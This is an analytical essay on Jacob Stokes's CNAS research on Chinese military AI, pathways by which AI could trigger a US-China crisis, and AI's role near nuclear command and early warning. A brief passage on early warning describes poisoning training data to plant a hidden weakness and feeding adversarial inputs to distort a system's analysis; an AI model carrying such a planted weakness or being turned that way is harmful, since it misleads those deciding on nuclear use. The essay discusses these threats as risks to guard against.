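# Jacob Stokes on Military AI and the Risk of Crisis between the United States and China

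## Who Jacob Stokes is and how he reads China's military AI

Jacob Stokes studies China's foreign and military policy at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, where he is a senior fellow and deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program. Since 2023 he has written, alone and with colleagues, about what could happen as the United States and China build artificial intelligence into their armed forces. He thinks military AI could make a war between them more likely. He wants the US government to stay ahead in the technology while negotiating with China over a few dangers that neither side wants. Much of this depends on what military AI the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has and what it is trying to get.

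Stokes came to the subject from government. According to *Jacob Stokes*, his biography at the think tank CNAS, he worked at the White House as one of Joe Biden's national security aides while Biden was vice president. He advised Senator Amy Klobuchar on foreign and defense policy and worked on the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the risks in the relationship. He was also an analyst at the U.S. Institute of Peace. CNAS (2021) welcomed him "back" as a fellow in April 2021, and CNAS (2022) named him a senior fellow in October 2022.

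His main works on AI are these:

- July 2023: *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a CNAS report that he wrote with Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene contributing. It holds the fullest version of the argument.
- February 2024: *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), his testimony to the commission he once worked for. He adapted part of it from the 2023 report.
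- February 2025: *Averting AI Armageddon*, on AI and nuclear weapons, with Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker.
- November 2025: *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (2025), an opinion article for Breaking Defense with his CNAS colleagues Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin.
- May 2026: *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a CNAS article with Daniel Remler.

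The 2023 CNAS report defines "military AI" as any AI system with a military use, including both a program that predicts when a truck engine will fail and a drone that picks its own targets. It defines "strategic risks" as increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war between Washington and Beijing, and takes the term's wording from a statement that the American and Russian presidents issued in June 2021. Many analysts write about "strategic stability" instead, but the report avoids that phrase because it has many competing definitions, some of which cover only aspects of the nuclear balance. The wider term allows improved logistics to count as a possible cause of war if it helps tip the military balance. The definition includes no way to measure the size of a risk.

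### What the PLA wants from AI

Stokes explained to the commission that Chinese leaders describe military modernization as a series of stages. Mechanization means fielding modern equipment. Informatization means linking that equipment to networks such as GPS. Intelligentization means building AI, quantum computing, big data and other new technologies into the whole force. Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants the PLA to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035 and to be a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. In 2020 the Communist Party added a goal for 2027 of speeding up all three stages together instead of finishing one before starting the next. RAND (2026), which reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated journals published between January 2024 and July 2025, describes AI as central to intelligentization and intelligentization as a top priority of Xi's.

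China's interest in AI follows from how its strategists expect to win a modern war. They describe such a war as a confrontation between whole systems of weapons, to be won through "systems destruction warfare". US forces draw much of their strength from networking, which lets a ship fire at a target that only a distant aircraft or satellite can see. As Stokes explains the theory, this networking also makes each unit depend on the others. So the PLA may not need to sink the ship if it can attack the satellite link that sends the ship targeting data or the supply system that restocks its missiles. The PLA is developing this idea into an operational concept it calls "multidomain precision warfare".

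That takes AI because the weak points keep changing. Ships move, networks reroute around damage, and a target list from before the war is soon out of date. The attacker has to gather reports from many sensors, pass them along, work out which connection matters at that moment and strike it before the situation changes again. Stokes argues that only computers can process that much information fast enough.

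I find this persuasive as an account of what the PLA wants, but it doesn't show that the PLA can do it. A force that uses AI to find an enemy's weak links needs its own systems to keep working, and Chinese experts worry about this. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, read 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics. CSET found that many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military in fielding AI. They doubted that it could keep its networks secure and its communications running in an intense conflict, and they saw problems with its data and high-end sensors, which the PLA's approach depends on.

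### Weapons, support and command

For what the PLA actually buys, Stokes relied on an older CSET study. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, covers 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, out of more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. The money went to seven areas:

- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
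- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR)
- predictive maintenance and logistics
- information and electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- command and control
- automated target recognition

AI made up a small fraction of all purchases. The records were also more than three years old by the time Stokes testified, which is a long time in this field.

Stokes acknowledged that outsiders can see little of China's military AI. Observers can infer almost nothing about a drone's autonomy from its lack of a crew, because a pilot may be steering it from the ground or it may be able to navigate, choose a target and fire by itself. China exports more military drones than any other country, its commercial firms fly world-class swarms, and it is developing the FH-97A, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside a crewed one. The quality of the software in these aircraft remains unknown.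 Support systems such as maintenance software are even harder to observe because satellites can't photograph them. So Stokes reasons from civilian technology. He expects the PLA to adopt predictive maintenance early because businesses already use something similar, and he thinks the image recognition China developed for domestic surveillance probably helps with military ISR.

In command, control and communications (C3), Stokes expects the PLA's use of AI to advance through three levels of sophistication. The PLA would begin by using AI in cyberattacks on an opponent's C3. It would then use AI to run its own operations, for example to coordinate a swarm, allocate scarce munitions or draft battle plans with what Chinese experts have called a "command brain". At the highest level, AI would inform strategic and political decisions, but Stokes expects Chinese leaders to hesitate over this for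 some years because the technology will still be immature and the party insists on tight political control, particularly over nuclear weapons.

Newer evidence complicates that last forecast. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (public invitations to bid) that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which fits the middle level. But the PLA also asked for strategic tools that would comb news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tensions, and would help commanders allocate resources and set military objectives.

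None of this puts a machine in charge of a political decision, so Stokes could still be right about the hesitation. But it does suggest that the hesitation doesn't extend to taking advice from machines. A leader who keeps the final say but sees a crisis mainly through an AI system's forecasts has given up more control than Stokes's three levels imply.

### Four obstacles

Stokes gave the commission four reasons why the PLA might fall short or run late.

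The first is technology. The PLA could once copy or steal what other militaries had built, but intelligentization requires it to invent new weapons and new ways of using them, under American and allied technology controls. The procurement record partly supports his view. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sought chips designed by the US companies Nvidia and AMD, and asked for Chinese language models trained on American hardware. They also point out that a military can trail in frontier models and still put AI to use quickly. If they are right, the need to invent at the leading edge is less of a barrier than Stokes suggested, because much useful military AI is adapted from civilian AI.

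Civilian suppliers are already selling to the PLA. Stokes had called the practical scope of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of drawing on private technology for military ends, ambiguous. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 winners, they looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and together these won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Still, eleven of the fifteen leading suppliers belong to the old defense establishment, and the researchers are almost certain that many of the companies reporting no state ownership have informal or hidden ties to the state.

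Funding is another of the four obstacles. As the ships and aircraft of the past two decades age, their upkeep could crowd out spending on AI, especially if the Chinese economy struggles. The contract awards aren't enough to tell whether this will happen, because McFaul and colleagues had only public notices and the expensive programs are presumably classified. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, or roughly a quarter of a million dollars each, and a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year could keep funding contracts that small through most budget cuts. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in May through December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, so there is no sign of a funding shortage yet.

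Stokes saw two opposing impulses on political control. Commanders might distrust a system whose reasoning they can't inspect, in an army whose first duty is to obey the party. Or party leaders might trust a programmable machine more than they trust their officers. There is now evidence for both. Many of the Chinese experts in the CSET review feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or fire on friendly forces. Yet Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA values AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Stokes declined to predict which impulse would win, and that still looks sensible.

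The remaining obstacle combines personnel, bureaucracy and corruption. In his testimony, Stokes said the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA had created in 2015 for space, cyber and electronic warfare, appeared to hold most of the PLA's AI resources and authority. He warned that the force might not want to share what it created, and that the other services might not want to depend on it. Xi abolished the force in April 2024, less than three months after the testimony.

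Its space and cyber branches became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force. A new Information Support Force took over military networks and their defense, and all three now answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the high command that Xi chairs. The PLA gave no reason. The Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* presents the old force as probably a temporary home for these units until they could stand alone. Wuthnow (2025) disagrees in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, noting that the PLA had never before set up a major headquarters as a temporary arrangement. He thinks the force had become a "bureaucratic nuisance" because its space and cyber units went on working separately and the extra layer of management kept Xi from seeing sensitive programs clearly.

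If Wuthnow is right, Stokes was only briefly wrong about where the AI resources sat, and his diagnosis was correct throughout. It is less clear who holds those resources now. Wuthnow infers that the Information Support Force will push AI tools for commanders, since its job includes faster decision-making, but he presents this as a logical assumption, not something the PLA has announced. He also warns that the new forces could become smaller fiefdoms of the same kind, under a high command with little technical expertise. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* describes the division of space support work between the Aerospace Force and the Information Support Force as still incomplete in 2026, two years after the reform.

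### Does the PLA have autonomous weapons?

Stokes testified that the PLA has plenty of lethal force, but that as of early 2024 none of it "appears to have meaningful levels of autonomy" that come from AI. The Economist's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) repeated the sentence that July. The word "appears" limits the claim to public evidence, and "meaningful" leaves the threshold open, which matters because, as Stokes noted, there is no universal scale for measuring autonomy. He added that China's official policy on lethal autonomous weapons is ambiguous enough to let China field them later.

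The hardware has become more visible. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA prominently displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly with piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade is weak evidence on this point because, as Stokes himself said, observers can't judge a drone's software by looking at the drone. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says Beijing is deploying autonomous drone programs "at speed". That would count against Stokes if the drones choose their own targets, but "autonomous" can also mean that a drone flies its own route while a person decides when to shoot.

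The procurement studies give only limited help in answering this question. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for software to find, identify and track targets, including some to help missiles tell a target from background clutter and to improve the homing of torpedoes. These are components of an autonomous weapon. However, the researchers largely left requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles for later work, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were trials. The researchers also could not tell which projects had produced anything the PLA adopted. In a later Foreign Affairs article, *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) examined the PLA's wider push to build AI into its forces, and The Decoder's summary of their findings includes tests of AI for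 uncrewed combat vehicles.

Stokes's 2024 judgment that public information on specific fielded systems was sparse still holds, but the record of what the PLA is requesting and testing has since become very large. It would be rash to conclude that the PLA has no autonomous weapons because none has been confirmed. Stokes seems to have adjusted his wording accordingly. In May 2026 he and Remler called the Chinese military's AI aspirations "clear but untested" and contrasted them with US forces' use of AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran.

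## How military AI could start or worsen a US-China crisis

The 2023 CNAS report describes five "pathways" by which the use of military AI could raise the risk of war between the United States and China. Stokes covered the same material in his 2024 testimony. He called the list provisional because it was too early to know every risk.

### Small gains and the military balance

Stokes thinks the most likely source of danger may be the use of AI in mundane "back office" work such as maintenance, logistics, training and decision support. He expects many of AI's most practical near-term uses to be in this kind of work. If predictive maintenance keeps more of the PLA's aircraft flying, for example, China gets more military power for each renminbi it spends. Enough gains like this, together with modest improvements in weapons, could shift the military balance in Beijing's favor, and Stokes thinks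 the risk of conflict could then rise. He doesn't explain why, but presumably Chinese leaders who expect to win a war, over Taiwan for instance, are harder to deter from starting one.

Ranking this pathway first makes sense because it needs no breakthrough, but it is very hard to test. Stokes concedes that nobody can measure the shift precisely or attribute it to AI alone. If China attacked Taiwan in 2030, for example, historians could not determine how much of its confidence came from better software for managing spare parts.

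For the same reason, Stokes expects incremental change first and possibly revolutionary change later. A drone flying beside a crewed fighter improves on what the pilot could do alone. A complete change in air combat would probably require fully autonomous aircraft, which can stay up longer and maneuver harder because they carry no pilot. He also compares AI to electricity and railroads, whose eventual uses nobody could list in advance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found a similar order in the US military, where AI plays a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis but physical autonomous systems could prove harder to adopt.

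The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 suggests that "back office" understated the role of decision support. US forces chose targets with the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by Palantir. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is now the spread of AI into many more military settings, rather than autonomy itself. That fits Stokes's ranking, though AI spread faster than "incremental" implies.

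The strikes did not settle the war. By July the US commander in the region was reporting that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This matters for Stokes's first pathway because a government can start a war in the mistaken belief that it has an advantage, and AI may be good at producing that belief.

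### Less time and worse information

The second pathway is AI's effect on the decisions leaders make in a crisis. AI can shorten the time they have, because they feel they must respond as fast as their opponent's machines. It can give them bad information, such as a false warning that the other side is about to fire. A government may also be tempted to use AI to disrupt its rival's decisions with large-scale information operations. Stokes left this last danger to another witness, but Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, discusses it in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026). Qi expects AI to produce huge quantities of false audio, video and news, aimed at two countries that already suspect each other's intentions.

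All of these risks depend on people acting before they check. An article in Foreign Policy (2026) warns that language models fail in novel ways and that attackers can manipulate them, so checking is more important when people use these models.

The best evidence comes from the first day of the Iran war, when two US cruise missiles hit a girls' school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who told Bloomberg that military records still labeled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, that the Maven system recommended the site for attack, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

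The software does not deserve all the blame, because the bad information predated the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who put the fault on people. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) says the school was on preselected lists of verified targets, which suggests that it was not chosen during the fighting. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November.

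So the Minab strike is better evidence of the danger of bad inputs than of the danger of too little time. A fast system passed along an old mistake, the people reviewing its output didn't catch it, and the strike went ahead. The mistake didn't start the war, because the United States had already decided to attack Iran that day. In a standoff with China, a similar mistake could cause the first attack.

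### Drones and escalation

Stokes sees three ways in which autonomous uncrewed systems could make a crisis worse:

- **Deliberate escalation.** Leaders send a drone where they would not have sent a crew, because they expect fewer deaths or because the drone is more capable. The danger depends on the rival not seeing the drone as a lesser step.
- **Inadvertent escalation.** One side takes a planned step that the other finds more provocative than expected. This requires the two sides to disagree about what counts as provocation.
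- **Accident.** A machine makes an error or breaks down. That becomes a crisis if the other side takes the fault for an attack.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, gives a historical example of inadvertent escalation. In 1914 Germany marched through Belgium without anticipating that Britain would treat this as cause for war.

Accidents are the best documented of the three. In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and while officials rushed to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. Both boats were American, so the collision raised no questions about intent.

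It is less clear what would follow an encounter between two rivals' machines, but one precedent is reassuring. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with a US MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and caused it to crash, yet the two countries didn't go to war. In a CNAS report, Shugart suggests that uncrewed systems could even serve as a stabilizing "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, since the stakes are lower when no crew is aboard. Stokes worries that those lower stakes will make leaders bolder. Both could be right, since a government may be more willing to send a drone into danger and also more willing to forgive the loss of one. In that case, escalation may depend largely on whether the confrontation stays between machines.

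### An illustration: two drone ships collide

Stokes and Remler, writing for CNAS in May 2026, asked what happens when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's, but they did not work through an answer. The illustrative case below relies heavily on the CNAS report's list of what a navy can and cannot verify about an uncrewed vessel.

An American drone ship and a Chinese one could collide at night near a shoal that China claims, and the Chinese ship could begin to sink.

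1. Both navies can see a good deal. Their sensors show where the two ships were and how they were moving. They may also have the ships' own broadcasts, and images of their lights, markings and any visible weapons.
2. Beijing can't tell whether the American ship was steering itself or following a remote operator. It doesn't know how the ship's software was supposed to react when another vessel came close, or whether the navy or a contractor was running it. Washington is just as ignorant about the Chinese ship. Each side has its own records but no quick way to make the other believe them.
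3. Several explanations fit what they see. The cause could be a software fault or a deliberate ramming. One side may have forced the encounter to learn how the other's drone would react, or somebody may have fed a ship false position data. Each government will probably find a malfunction easier to believe in its own ship than in its rival's.
4. The wreck holds sensors and software that China doesn't want the United States to have. China sends a crewed ship to recover it, and the United States sends a destroyer to protect its own damaged vessel. Each regards its move as defensive and sees the other's as a threat. This is where inadvertent escalation begins.
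5. More warships arrive, all within missile range of one another. In modern naval combat the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, so a captain who expects an attack has a reason to fire first.

The danger grows at the fourth step, when crews arrive while the cause of the collision is still unknown. The collision is probably not the most dangerous moment, because nobody has died and both governments could accept the loss of a boat.

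Some of the conditions for such a crisis already exist. AsiaOne's *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026) reports that a small Californian company's sea drone sailed close to a Chinese warship on June 16, inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. A Chinese captain would have had trouble telling whether the US Navy had sent it. Xinhua's *Chinese navy tracks U.S. warship near Nansha Qundao* (2026) reports an October statement by the Chinese military that it had tracked the USS Charleston near Xianbin Jiao, a disputed shoal in the South China Sea, and that the ship had "illegally intruded". After a collision in such a place, Beijing and Washington would probably begin by disagreeing about whether the American vessel had a right to be there.

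### Surveillance without rules

AI is good at finding patterns in masses of data, which makes it especially useful for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). It could also enable new kinds of surveillance in areas where norms are weak or absent, and Stokes gives some surveillance balloons as an example. He says little in his testimony about how this would lead to a crisis. It would probably happen because the country being watched couldn't tell routine spying from preparation for an attack and had no accepted rule for responding. Spy satellites rarely cause crises, because governments have lived with them for decades.

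In February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and the incident shows that unfamiliar surveillance can damage relations quickly. CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) cited it as a sign of how easily the two countries could miscalculate. But the paper also noted that balloons are a 200-year-old technology, so the incident supports Stokes's point about weak norms and tells us little about AI.

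A crisis could also start underwater. Horowitz (2026) testified that China can use increasingly sophisticated uncrewed undersea vehicles, along with sensors and submarines, to offset the American advantage in undersea warfare. If the US Navy found one of those vehicles outside a submarine base, it would have to guess whether the vehicle was there to listen or to attack.

### "Use or lose"

The last pathway is through command, control and communications (C3), where AI could help each side direct its own forces and attack the other's systems. Stokes argues that in a crisis, this combination could create "use or lose" pressure. A commander who expects a cyberattack to cut off missile units within the hour can either order them to fire now or risk losing the ability to give that order. If commanders on the other side reason the same way, both sides have a motive to strike first even though neither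 wants a war.

This pressure arises only if they believe an attack on C3 would succeed quickly and that they couldn't recover from it. A force that can lose its headquarters and keep fighting has less reason to hurry. But some of the pressure exists without AI. The PLA plans to open a war with sudden attacks on its enemy's networks, and Shugart's CNAS report notes that Chinese missiles would be much more effective against aircraft still on the ground and ships still in port.

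Stokes's argument for this pathway is theoretical, and the Iran war gives only indirect evidence for it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 2,000 command-and-control targets hit in the first 38 days. The opening strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader. A government watching this might decide to fire early in any war with the United States. But it might also notice that Iran was still fighting nine months later. That would be a reason to wait, though leaders in a crisis may not have it in mind.

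### Could AI make a crisis less likely?

The five pathways describe only dangers because the 2023 report defined them that way. In a 2025 study for the British government, RAND Europe criticized the wider debate for stressing risks at the expense of opportunities. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) identifies significant risks but accepts that AI can improve situational awareness and help people make better-informed decisions. A president who can see that the other side's ships are returning to port has less reason to fear an attack. Most collisions at sea result from human error, and autonomous navigation might prevent some of them.

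The wartime record so far offers little support for this hope. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This finding covers only one system, which American forces used mainly for speed. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts think an automated comparison with public maps could flag errors like the one at Minab. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore don't get them. AI could reduce the risk of war if militaries used it to question their own assumptions, but they will want speed most during a crisis.

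### How Chinese analysts see the danger

Chinese analysts share many of these worries. Qi expects AI to shorten decision time, mislead people through opaque algorithms and unreliable data, and speed up escalation. He thinks the risks are fairly limited at the tactical level, although they can spread. He sees greater risks at the level of a whole theater, where AI links sensors and weapons across the services and an isolated incident could turn into a confrontation before commanders regain control. Many of the experts in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the review of Chinese journal articles, shared these fears and also worried that the PLA's testing and evaluation were not robust enough. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, has published a warning that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent, the same problem as in the drone-ship case.

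The experts agree on this, but PLA officers may act differently in a crisis. Still, Shugart's CNAS report finds that Chinese military doctrine also shows a strong interest in "effective control" of crises, including avoiding accidental war.

Stokes worries that AI could tip the military balance toward China, while Qi worries about the race itself, in which each side feels pressure to build more when the other develops new systems. Qi thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, where two countries arm only to protect what they have, because the United States and China also want to use AI to shift the balance in their own favor. If he is right, the American lead that Stokes wants might deter China from starting a war but also push it to field AI before the technology is ready.

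## Where AI meets nuclear weapons

Most of the dangers in the 2023 report begin with conventional forces. In February 2025, Stokes and three co-authors turned to nuclear weapons in CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon*. The United States and Russia used to dominate the nuclear order, but China is making its arsenal larger and more sophisticated, and the authors think the result is a "more volatile" order of three powers.

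Three powers are harder to balance than two. If Washington builds enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, each faces an American force larger than the one needed to deter it alone, and so has a reason to build more. In its press release *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), CNAS described the change more cautiously, writing that the old order "has started to give way". That wording is strong enough for the rest of the argument, and it is easier to defend because China's arsenal is still smaller than the other two.

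### Three points of contact

The authors see three places where AI could affect nuclear risk. One is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people and links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. StratNews Global's *Study Flags Perils Of Mixing AI With Nuclear Weapons*, a news summary of the report, says the time pressure that Stokes expects in any crisis is a worry here too. That pressure would be worst in a country that plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. The retired US general Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that its leaders might have only minutes. If software gives them a finished assessment and a ranked list of responses, they have little time to question either.

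AI could also change the nuclear balance, meaning what weapons each side has and whether they would survive an attack. It could do so by helping one side find the weapons that the other hides.

The last is entanglement, where a conventional operation threatens nuclear forces. For example, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked five Russian airbases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the drones reportedly hit bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but China could not be so sure after a similar American attack.

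AI could also cause entanglement by accident. A satellite might both guide conventional missiles and carry nuclear warnings. Software that searches for the most important link in an enemy's network could recommend that satellite as a target without any sign that it has a nuclear role.

### Finding missiles and submarines

A nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back. Stokes calls nuclear weapons survivable if they are hard for an enemy to locate and destroy. A counterforce strike is an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Countries protect their missiles from such strikes by moving them around on trucks or hiding them in submarines.

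Stokes told the commission in 2024 that AI could weaken this protection by analyzing data from many sensors together. A single satellite image might show a truck that could be a missile launcher. Software could compare the image with radar tracks, radio signals and earlier images, work out which trucks behave like launchers, and keep following them. A similar method might work for submarines, especially with new quantum sensors. Stokes described these uses as "still only theoretical" but possibly feasible in the medium term.

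The attacker would need to be extremely good at finding and destroying launchers. Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers, and an American strike had a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, one would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 37 percent. This simple calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but a single event could affect many launchers at once, such as a jammed satellite that saves dozens of them or a breakthrough in tracking that exposes them all.

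Chinese experts fear that the United States will get this capability, according to Stokes, who cites a 2019 paper by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. He adds that Chinese experts also worry about autonomous drones as a new means of counterforce. China has more reason to worry than its rivals because it has fewer weapons and because its policy of never using nuclear weapons first means that it must be able to absorb an attack and still retaliate. A few surviving missiles might not be enough to retaliate effectively. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on AI and deterrence, mentions that some theorists also expect AI to improve missile defenses and help disable command networks.

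An obvious response for China is to build more launchers. If each launcher has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all of them falls from 37 percent with 100 launchers to 13 percent with 200. Fear of American AI could therefore contribute to China's build-up, though Stokes offers this only as one possible reason among several. It is probably not the main one, because China was already expanding its arsenal when the tracking technology was still theoretical. But missile forces take years to build, so a government that waited for proof of the threat would respond too late.

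An article in Lawfare also disputes that AI will make nuclear arsenals useless, arguing that countries would harden their forces if they saw the danger coming. AI is therefore less likely to disarm China, but Stokes's worry remains because China could respond with an arms race.

### Three factors, applied to early warning

According to the CNAS authors, the danger of a particular use of AI depends on the role of humans, whether the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and how AI affects the balance between offense and defense. Early warning, where satellites and radar watch for missile launches, is a good case for applying all three factors.

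In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) uses the incident to show how AI might remove this kind of human judgment. A military that trusted its software completely could cut the number of watch officers. If it kept them, they could fall into automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, and pass on a false warning.

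Horowitz explains that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones to learn from. The algorithm might then misread something the simulation left out. Radar operators who check the warning by separate means could catch the mistake. But if the same software interprets both the satellite and the radar data, it becomes a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system. One flaw could then make the two sensors seem to confirm each other.

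The offense-defense question is whether AI makes a warning system easier to fool than to protect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists several methods of attack. An enemy could poison the training data to plant a hidden weakness, or feed the finished system inputs designed to distort its analysis. Defenders can use AI to look for such tampering, but large models are opaque and the damage may spread before anyone notices it.

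AI could still have a place in early warning. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and list greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities. Software that provides a second assessment, which officers can overrule, might have supported Petrov's doubts. The same software would be far more dangerous if it were the only source of the alarm.

### What a human in the loop secures

The CNAS authors make eight recommendations to US policymakers:

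- Build expertise on how all three countries approach AI and nuclear weapons.
- Include AI in diplomacy on nuclear and other strategic risks, and those risks in diplomacy on AI.
- Promote norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear arsenals and other strategic capabilities.
- Develop policy and technical criteria for exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes.
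- Consider AI in oversight and reviews of the US arsenal.
- Invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities, so that those systems are more resilient and rivals have less reason to attack them.
- Consult allies about how AI affects extended deterrence, the American promise to protect them.
- Pursue risk reduction and crisis management with China and Russia, while recognizing the obstacles.

The call for criteria is the most valuable item, because "human in the loop" is a vague promise. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made it in some form, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). China and the United States jointly affirmed human control over nuclear use in 2024. But the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) found that a 2025 Chinese white paper on arms control returned to older wording about human control of "relevant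 weapon systems", which doesn't specify the systems.

Even a firm promise to keep a human in the loop covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan argues that AI can shape that decision long before it reaches a president, through intelligence reports, conventional sensors and planning tools. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more systems outside NC3 feed information into them. Leaders might not know that AI had influenced what they were reading. Shaw and colleagues report a similar concern among the Nuclear Threat Initiative's advisers, that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". They add that an enemy could use AI to deceive or blackmail the people who run nuclear forces.

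Useful criteria would therefore have to cover more than who gives the order. They might require someone to confirm a warning with data that no AI system has processed, and set a minimum time for doing so. Shanahan proposes that staff disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a rule is hard to enforce because an analyst may not know how a colleague produced a summary.

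AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this worry is misplaced because leaders, especially authoritarian ones, would never give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. In China, only Xi can order a launch. On this view, the 2024 statement was easy to make because neither side had considered handing that decision to AI. The article also argues that leaders probably wouldn't follow a machine's advice against their own judgment.

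That is persuasive about the launch order, but it doesn't address Shanahan's point about what leaders see. Leaders would find it hard to reject a false picture of events when all their advisers see the same one.

Governments may also see some benefit in automation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, presumably because an enemy can't count on a frightened leader backing down. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter with a similar purpose. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviets fully deployed it.

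It is unclear how far AI has entered nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision procedures. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries in 2026 as racing to put AI tools into nuclear command systems. The situation may have changed between the two accounts, or they may differ on what counts as part of a nuclear system.

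### Could experience make AI safer?

Horowitz thinks the danger may shrink with time. People often overestimate a new technology and stop looking for errors. Later the technology improves and users learn its faults, though they sometimes end up trusting it too little. The goal is calibration, where users' trust matches the technology's real performance. If he is right, the early years of military AI are the riskiest.

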